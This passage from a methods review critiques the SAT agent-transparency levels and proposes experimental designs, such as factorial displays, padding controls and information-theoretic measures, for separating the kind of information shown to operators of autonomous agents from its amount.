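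*A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* instead sorts information by its direction. Its model combines the information a robot gives a person with the actions the robot takes in response to information from that person. People should easily agree on who is informing whom. But the disputes over the SAT levels all concern information passing from agent to operator, so this scheme would put every contested item in the same category.

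Hildebrandt reports that in 2023 Endsley distinguished transparency, which makes the system's state available in real time, from explainability, which helps people build an understanding of the system in retrospect. A designer could use this distinction to keep a live display short. The operator needs the supply robot's current position at once, but an explanation of how it weighs delay against danger might wait for a debriefing. People could also agree fairly easily on when a display provides a piece of information. But the statement "the field would have overheated the motors" mixes a reason with a forecast whether it appears during the mission or in the debriefing.

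### Reporting items without levels

Researchers could also stop assigning levels and list what each display showed. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, show how precise the items can be. The agent programming language they started with removed a task from an agent's list whether it succeeded or failed, so the list didn't show which had happened. They gave each task one of four statuses: pending, active, success or failure.

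They also defined progress as the number of steps the agent has reached divided by the total number in its current course of action. In their example, an agent at the third of four steps has made 75% progress. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step alternative, its progress falls to 40%. They used automated checking to confirm that, in a delivery drone example, completed tasks end as successes and blocked tasks end as failures.

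With definitions like these, two people should almost always agree on how to sort information into the levels. The 75% counts completed steps, so it describes the present and does not predict when the agent will finish. An operator might still take it to mean that a quarter of the time remains, and be badly wrong if the last step is a long flight. That misreading would not change the sorting, which depends only on what the designer put on the screen, and a precise definition settles that.

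The list lacks guidance about what to include, and Archibald and colleagues leave it to future work to determine what people most need to see. Nearly everything in this example would be Level 1 information. The SAT levels would at least prompt a designer to add the reason for the drone's route.

Swarm researchers have kept the SAT model and added detail to it. Chen reports that in 2019 Roundtree and colleagues identified difficulties with achieving all three levels for swarms. One likely cause is that "current state" could mean the position of each robot or the shape and direction of the whole group. *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) uses the SAT definition but assesses displays with a map of factors, five of which affect transparency directly and others indirectly. This map can give a fuller account of why one display works better than another, but it does little to decide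 whether an arrival time is a reason or a forecast.

Ships may be a better setting for reporting by item, because navigators already share definitions of course, speed and closest approach. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, evaluates a transparency model for autonomous collision avoidance at sea, and a list of standard navigational items would let other researchers repeat such work closely. That list would not help them compare a ship with a robot mule. Dropping the levels altogether makes each study clearer but removes the common vocabulary for comparing different machines.

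Bhaskara's labels, which run from low to very high transparency, give different studies a common vocabulary, but people could agree on which condition ranked highest without knowing what any of the conditions contained.

### Six items under three schemes

The uncertainty grid and the division of forecasts are the strongest proposals because each gives an explicit rule for items whose level is unclear under the 2014 definitions, while keeping most of the original structure. The next table applies each proposal separately to six items from the 2014 report.

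| Item | Original levels | Uncertainty grid | Divided forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of past performance | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 2 as a reason; Level 3 uncertainty as a guide to reliability | Level 2, since a record is not a forecast |
| Time for each available vehicle to reach the target | Level 2 | Level 2 | Comparison forecast |
| Time for the chosen plan to finish | Level 3 | Level 3 | Plan forecast |
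| Fuel that a suggested plan would use | Level 2 | Level 2 | Plan forecast |
| Missing information about shelter from enemy fire | Level 2 | Level 2 uncertainty | Level 2 |
| Doubt about an old weather report | Level 3 | Level 1 uncertainty | Unclear, since it can affect both kinds of forecast |

The grid's most useful changes are to the last two items. It presents the missing information about shelter as an explicit doubt about one of the robot's reasons, and it moves the doubt about the weather report next to the report itself, where an operator is more likely to notice it. But it leaves travel time at Level 2 and completion time at Level 3 without explanation.

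Forecasts can be divided into comparison forecasts, which help the operator see why the agent chose one option over others, and plan forecasts, which tell her what to expect from the plan. Travel times for several vehicles are comparison forecasts, while the completion time is a plan forecast. The fuel figure moves to the plan forecasts because, in the 2014 example, it shows how much a new plan would add to the fuel already committed. It would become a comparison forecast if the display showed the fuel for two rival plans side by side.

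The two schemes can be combined because they classify different things, doubts and forecasts. The combined version would have four rows (current state and plans, reasons, comparison forecasts, and plan forecasts) and two columns. It would pass the agreement test on most of these items, though performance history is the most likely exception. The number of possible displays would rise from 18 to 54, which is far too many for one experiment and probably too many for a designer to consider. Designers could keep using Chen's three questions, and researchers could use the finer categories to describe what they had built.

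If the levels were redefined, comparison with older studies would be the hardest thing to preserve. Researchers can reclassify the contents of an older display if the paper pictures it or quotes its text, but not if the paper gives only labels such as "reasoning" and "projection". New studies could avoid adding to the problem by publishing an image of every display and listing both the original SAT level and the new category for each item.

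## Experiments that could separate kind from amount

Even if researchers agreed on the level of every item, the usual experiments would not show whether operators benefit from the kind of information or from its amount, because in a cumulative design a display that adds a level also adds items. Helldin's 2014 study of target classification had this problem. The researchers noted that the display with the agent's reasoning also contained much more information than the others, according to *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017).

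In a hypothetical experiment, operators accept or refuse a supply robot's plans, and each SAT level adds four items to the display. The operators decide correctly 60% of the time with Level 1, 72% with Levels 1 and 2, and 76% with all three. The kind of information may explain the gains, with Level 2's reasons adding 12 percentage points and Level 3's projections adding 4. The amount may also explain them, if any four extra items would add 12 points and the next four another 4, regardless of content. The results from these three displays fit both explanations, so an experimenter needs displays for which the two predict different results.

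| Display | Items | If kinds add up | If only amount matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 8 | 72% | 72% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 76% | 76% |
| Levels 1 and 3 | 8 | 64% | 72% |
| Level 1 and four padding items | 8 | 60% | 72% |
| Levels 1 and 2 and four padding items | 12 | 72% | 76% |

Padding here means true statements that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the serial number of the robot's map. A fuller display could still help by making operators look longer before they answer, or by giving them the impression that the agent has been thorough. The improvement could also come partly from the kind of information and partly from the amount, which would put the results between the two columns.

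### Each level alone

The simplest alternative to stacking is to give each level alone to a separate group. With four items in each display, the amount explanation predicts that all three groups will score 60%. The kind explanation predicts different scores, but calculating them requires a fourth group with no display. If that group scored 50% by guessing, Level 1 would add 10 points, and the Level 2 and Level 3 groups should score 62% and 54%.

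This design doesn't suit a task in which the operator accepts or refuses a plan, because she has to see the plan, which is Level 1 information. If Level 2 alone did badly, operators might simply not have known what was being explained. The design works better when the operator can watch the agent act. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* gives the example of a driving assistant that explains in bad weather why it is adapting its help. The driver can already feel what the car is doing.

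In 2022, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey reported an experiment of this sort with 180 people in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*. Players defended cities by firing at incoming missiles, some of which were going to miss. An aiming agent that made the right decision 80% of the time could move the crosshair, and players could take over from it. Each of six groups of 30 used a different display, both with the aiming agent and without it, so the levels were separate rather than cumulative. Each level had two displays, a descriptive one that informed the player's own decision and a prescriptive one that steered the player towards a choice.

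The table shows how players' scores in sessions with a display but no aiming agent differed from their scores in sessions with no help. Recall is the share of threatening missiles that players hit. Precision is the share of hit missiles that were threats, and F1 combines the two.

| Display | Level and type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1, prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
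| Numbers giving the order of priority | 1, descriptive | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Squares, larger for more important targets | 2, prescriptive | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Paths showing where missiles were heading | 2, descriptive | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Lines showing the agent's planned order of targets | 3, prescriptive | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Graph of performance and its trend | 3, descriptive | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

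Daronnat and colleagues concluded that Level 1 displays led to better performance and that Level 3 displays brought no clear improvement. The first conclusion depends heavily on the priority numbers. Averaging the two displays at each level gives a change in F1 of about +0.01 for Level 1, +0.04 for Level 2 and −0.04 for Level 3. Level 1 does best only in the raw scores, which don't account for how well each group played without help. The two Level 1 displays differed from each other by 0.09, as did the two Level 3 displays, and this is more than the difference between any two level averages. A designer would therefore learn more from knowing which display a group had used than from knowing only the display's level.

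How the displays are classified matters here too. Daronnat and colleagues describe Level 3 as what the agent will do next, so they put its planned order of targets there. The 2014 definition puts proposed actions at Level 1, along with current performance, which was part of the graph. Daronnat and colleagues treated the missile paths as reasons, but the paths are forecasts of where the missiles will land. So under the 2014 definitions, the clearest forecast in the experiment was one of the more helpful displays, and the least helpful display showed a plan.

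The experiment shows that different information can have different effects even when it isn't stacked. It can't rule out amount as the cause, because Daronnat and colleagues don't report matching the displays for amount of information, and a number beside each missile is quicker to take in than a set of crossing paths. They found no significant differences in workload or in players' ratings of their own situation awareness. According to the paper's results section, players with the aiming agent trusted it less when they saw the threat shapes than when they saw its plan, but the discussion reports the reverse.

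### Reasons and projections over a common Level 1

A factorial design avoids the problem of showing reasons without a plan. Everyone sees Level 1, and the experimenter independently adds or omits the reasons (Level 2) and the projections (Level 3). This gives four displays: Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, Levels 1 and 3, and all three levels. The usual experiments leave out only the display with Levels 1 and 3.

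The two middle displays each have eight items in the invented example, so a difference between them can't come from the number of items. The design also measures how the two kinds interact:

interaction = (all three − Levels 1 and 2) − (Levels 1 and 3 − Level 1)

The first bracket is the gain from projections when reasons are present, and the second is the gain when reasons are absent. If the effects of the kinds add up, Levels 1 and 3 give 64% and the interaction is (76 − 72) − (64 − 60) = 0. If only amount matters, Levels 1 and 3 give 72% and the interaction is (76 − 72) − (72 − 60) = −8, because the second batch of items adds less than the first. On the strict ladder reading, projections are useless without reasons, so the score stays at 60% and the interaction is (76 − 72) − (60 − 60) = +4.

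However, a score of 72% would not prove that only amount matters. Reasons and projections can overlap in content, so either might add 12 points alone but only 4 when the other is already shown. The prediction of 64% holds only without this interaction. The padded displays can separate the two explanations. If Levels 1 and 3 together give 72% but Level 1 with padding gives 60%, the operators were using the content of the projections.

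Small experiments also favour the amount explanation, because it predicts no difference between the two middle displays and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 64% and 72% at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 530 independent decisions for each display. Detecting an interaction of −8 takes about 1,000. In Chan's experiment, 27 people each made 20 scored decisions with each display, or 540 per display, but only 162 of those concerned wrong recommendations. Decisions by the same person also aren't fully independent, although comparing each participant's own scores across displays recovers some precision.

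If the same participants see every display, those who have already seen the agent's reasons may remember how it weighs fuel against time and apply this to a later display that is supposed to omit reasons. Varying the order of the displays spreads this problem among the conditions but does not remove it. Using a separate group for each display avoids it but requires more people.

None of the experiments described here gave operators Levels 1 and 3, as defined in 2014, without Level 2, and nobody appears to have published such a test. Daronnat and colleagues came closest in the sessions that combined the aiming agent with a Level 3 display, because the moving crosshair showed what the agent was doing. Players left more of the aiming to the agent when they saw its plan than when they saw the threat shapes or either Level 2 display. This result is evidence about the effect of showing a plan rather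 than projected outcomes.

Other researchers have used factorial designs for related questions. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes a simulated landing task in which people judged whether to carry out a proposed trajectory. One group received no information about conditions at the site, one received that context, one received a local explanation, and the fourth apparently received both. This design would separate kind from amount if reasons and projections replaced context and explanation, and if everyone saw the proposed action.

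Tatasciore's experiment on transparency and confidence information, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), was also factorial. In it, 131 students each made 200 decisions about uninhabited vehicles. The high-transparency display added Levels 2 and 3 together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of projections. The researchers equated the low-transparency display with Level 1, but it also showed the importance of each vehicle capability, which is part of the reasoning. The format would still suit a four-display experiment well, since it collected up to 13,100 decisions for each transparency condition.

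### The maritime experiment

A set of displays for ships also comes close to separating kind from amount, but does not fully do so. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues described three overlays for the radar screen of a person supervising an autonomous ship. The first showed the ship's decision, including its planned track and whether it would give way. The second added the analysis, such as which vessels posed a risk and where the ship had room to manoeuvre. The third added the input data, with labels for all the other vessels and the status of the sensors. The researchers started with the decision because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision.

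These overlays are cumulative, but they divide the information differently from the SAT levels. Projections have no separate layer. A forecast of how close another ship will come is part of the analysis, because the system uses it to decide which ship is dangerous.

The experiment followed in 2024, in Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. Thirty-four navigators interpreted the system's information in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency offset this effect on how well the navigators understood the system's reasoning. They took longer to understand the decisions and planned actions when the display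 also showed the reasoning.

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the four levels as varying both "the amount and type of information", so a trend across all four can't separate the two. The middle conditions could separate them only if one showed decisions with analysis and the other showed decisions with input data, which would form a factorial design with the simplest and fullest displays. None of the three overlays from 2023 shows decisions with input data but no analysis, so the fourth condition would have to. If it was a bare radar screen instead, the experiment only added another step to a sequence in which amount and type change together. Even the factorial design would compare only analysis with input data, leaving the effect of projections unknown.

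The longer comprehension times, too, could be due to either the kind or the amount of information. Reasoning may take longer to absorb than other kinds of information, but the analysis overlay also added coloured targets, labels, a manoeuvring indicator and two tables.

### Displays with the same amount of information

Another experiment might fix the number of items and vary the mixture of kinds. It could compare the eight-item display of Levels 1 and 2 to one that has four Level 1 items, two reasons and two projections. If only amount matters, both give 72%. If the effects of the kinds add up and every item within a level is equally useful, the mixed display gives 60 + 6 + 2 = 68%.

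However, items within a level are rarely equally useful. "The field offers no cover" may determine the supply robot's route, while "the track is drier in summer" hardly matters. If the two reasons on the mixed display provided all the benefit of Level 2, and the two projections all the benefit of Level 3, the display would score 76%. If none of the four items helped, it would score 60%. The score would then depend more on which items were selected than on the levels. Giving different participants different selections would average out this effect and show which items matter most.

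A matched experiment also has to hold the format constant. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes tests, with nautical students and licensed navigators, of layers that use labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of a ship's operation. Mixing formats is sensible design, since a moving simulation may be the best way to show a manoeuvre. But if an experiment used animated projections and written reasons, people might do better with the projections because the animation was easier to follow. Using plain sentences for both would make the results easier to interpret, though the interface would be less attractive.

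### Padding as a control

Padding directly tests whether extra material helps regardless of its content. In the invented example, adding four padding items to Level 1 should leave accuracy at 60% if only kind matters and raise it to 72% if only amount matters. Adding four to a display of Levels 1 and 2 gives a control for the full display. If the padded version scores 72% and the full display 76%, the four-point difference comes from the projections themselves.

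This control matters in practice because several experiments suggest that more transparency makes people more willing to agree with automated advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier studies in which transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but mostly by leading them to accept more of the right advice. It also reports a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which, with greater transparency, participants showed more bias towards the automation, rejected less of its wrong advice, and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

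Chan's experiment suggests a mixed effect. Staff at an Australian defence laboratory identified ships with help from an agent that was right 70% of the time. The Level 1 display used coloured marks for three attributes, the second added a written reason for each, and the third added written projections.

| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 84% | 83% | 1.99 |
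| Levels 1 and 2 | 94% | 76% | 2.23 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 98% | 81% | 2.66 |

The differences in correct rejection were not significant, but Chan's measure of response bias shifted significantly towards acceptance when the display added reasons, and did not shift again when it added projections. Sensitivity rose significantly only when the display added projections. This could mean that the reasons persuaded people to accept the recommendation and the projections helped them judge it. But any text beside the recommendation might have been as persuasive as the reasons. A display with filler text of the same length in place of the reasons would have tested this.

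Overall accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose three in eight of the supply robot's plans are wrong, and operators with Level 1 accept 66% of the good plans and refuse 50% of the bad ones, which makes them right 60% of the time. If padding raises their acceptance of both good and bad plans by ten percentage points, they accept 76% of the good plans and refuse 40% of the bad ones. Their overall accuracy rises to 62.5% because most plans are good, although they are hardly any better at telling good plans from bad ones.

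The test assumes that padding does not distract. If participants scored 55% with the padded display, the extra amount might still have helped by making them look longer, but sorting through irrelevant facts might have done more harm. Participants may also soon realise that the padding is useless and stop reading it, so it can't fully imitate useful information. An experimenter can check both problems by recording where people look and asking them afterwards which items they used. Telling people in advance that some items are irrelevant would make the padding easier to dismiss, but if they aren't told, they may imagine that it is relevant.

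### How to measure the amount

All of these designs need a measure of amount, and the obvious measures disagree. A pie chart with four wedges could count as one item or four. Chan's displays always covered three attributes, so a count of attributes stays the same while the number of statements rises. Word counts are easier to reproduce, but they don't apply to icons, and a short phrase such as "80% chance of success" may need a lot of thought.

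Reading time seems closer to what overloads an operator, but decision time is a poor substitute for it because it includes the time spent weighing the options. In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, people decided faster with the high-transparency display even though it contained more information, presumably because it left them less to work out. Stowers and colleagues, by contrast, found slower responses. A pilot study could avoid the problem by timing people as they read each display, before they learn what they have to decide. Adjusting the final results for reading time is riskier, because a good reason may help by making people stop and think, and the adjustment would remove that benefit.

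People may also leave much of a display unread. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a way to control this. Two groups viewed the same three screens about conditions at a Mars landing site, but one group also had to answer a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest. That group had to process at least some of the information, though the amount on display was the same for both. Researchers running a factorial experiment on the SAT levels could use such questions to check that participants had read the projections before concluding that projections don't help.

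Information theory offers a more exact measure, the number of bits a display conveys. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If the supply robot has four equally common motives, an icon that shows which one applies conveys two bits. An arrival time that falls in any of 16 equally likely five-minute slots conveys four bits. If the robot is always green, a note about its color conveys nothing after the first trial. Padding therefore has to change from trial to trial, or the padded display will soon convey no more than the plain one.

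In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tested whether such quantities match people's experience of explanations. They explained an agent's reward function, which scores situations by weighting their features, much as the convoy planner weighted time against danger. Their method groups similar situations together and chooses the grouping that maximises:

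I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the full set of features, Z is the simplified explanation and Y is the reward. The complexity, I(X;Z), is the number of bits the explanation keeps about the features. The informativeness, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits it keeps about the reward. A larger β gives a simpler explanation.

Sanneman and colleagues found that complexity correlated with workload in both settings they tested, moving through a grid and collecting coloured samples. Participants' understanding of the features correlated with distortion, the error in predicting the reward from the explanation. A second measure of understanding, based on the agent's policy, correlated with distortion only in the grid setting. The sample setting needed more complicated pictures, so the complexity measure, in bits, probably missed some of the difficulty of reading them.

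In an experiment on the SAT levels, complexity would measure the amount of information and informativeness its usefulness. If Y is whether the robot's plan is right, padding adds complexity but no informativeness. The experimenter also has to account for what else the operator knows. "This plan assumes that the east road is open" doesn't help her judge whether the plan is right until she gets a message that the road is blocked, and then it helps a great deal. The useful quantity is therefore the information the display adds for an operator who has already read her messages. Nobody seems to have calculated this for a SAT display. The calculation requires a list of every possible situation and its probability, which is feasible in a simulation with a few hundred scripted trials but hardly anywhere else.

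For now, the best option is probably to combine item counts, word counts and reading times from a pilot study. If two displays match on all three, a difference in performance is unlikely to come from the amount of information. If they match on only one, the other two show which way the comparison might be biased.

### A reporting checklist

Authors of a transparency experiment could make its results much easier to interpret by doing the following:

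- State which combinations of levels the experiment left out, and why.
- Give the number of items and words on each display, with the rule for counting an item.
- Report reading time separately from decision time.
- Say what participants could learn about the agent without the display, for example by watching it move.
- Describe how they chose any padding or matched items, and whether participants read them.
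- Report proper use and correct rejection separately, with the number of right and wrong proposals behind each.
- Give the interaction between reasons and projections with a confidence interval, even when it is not significant.
- Say whether each participant used one display or several, and in what order.
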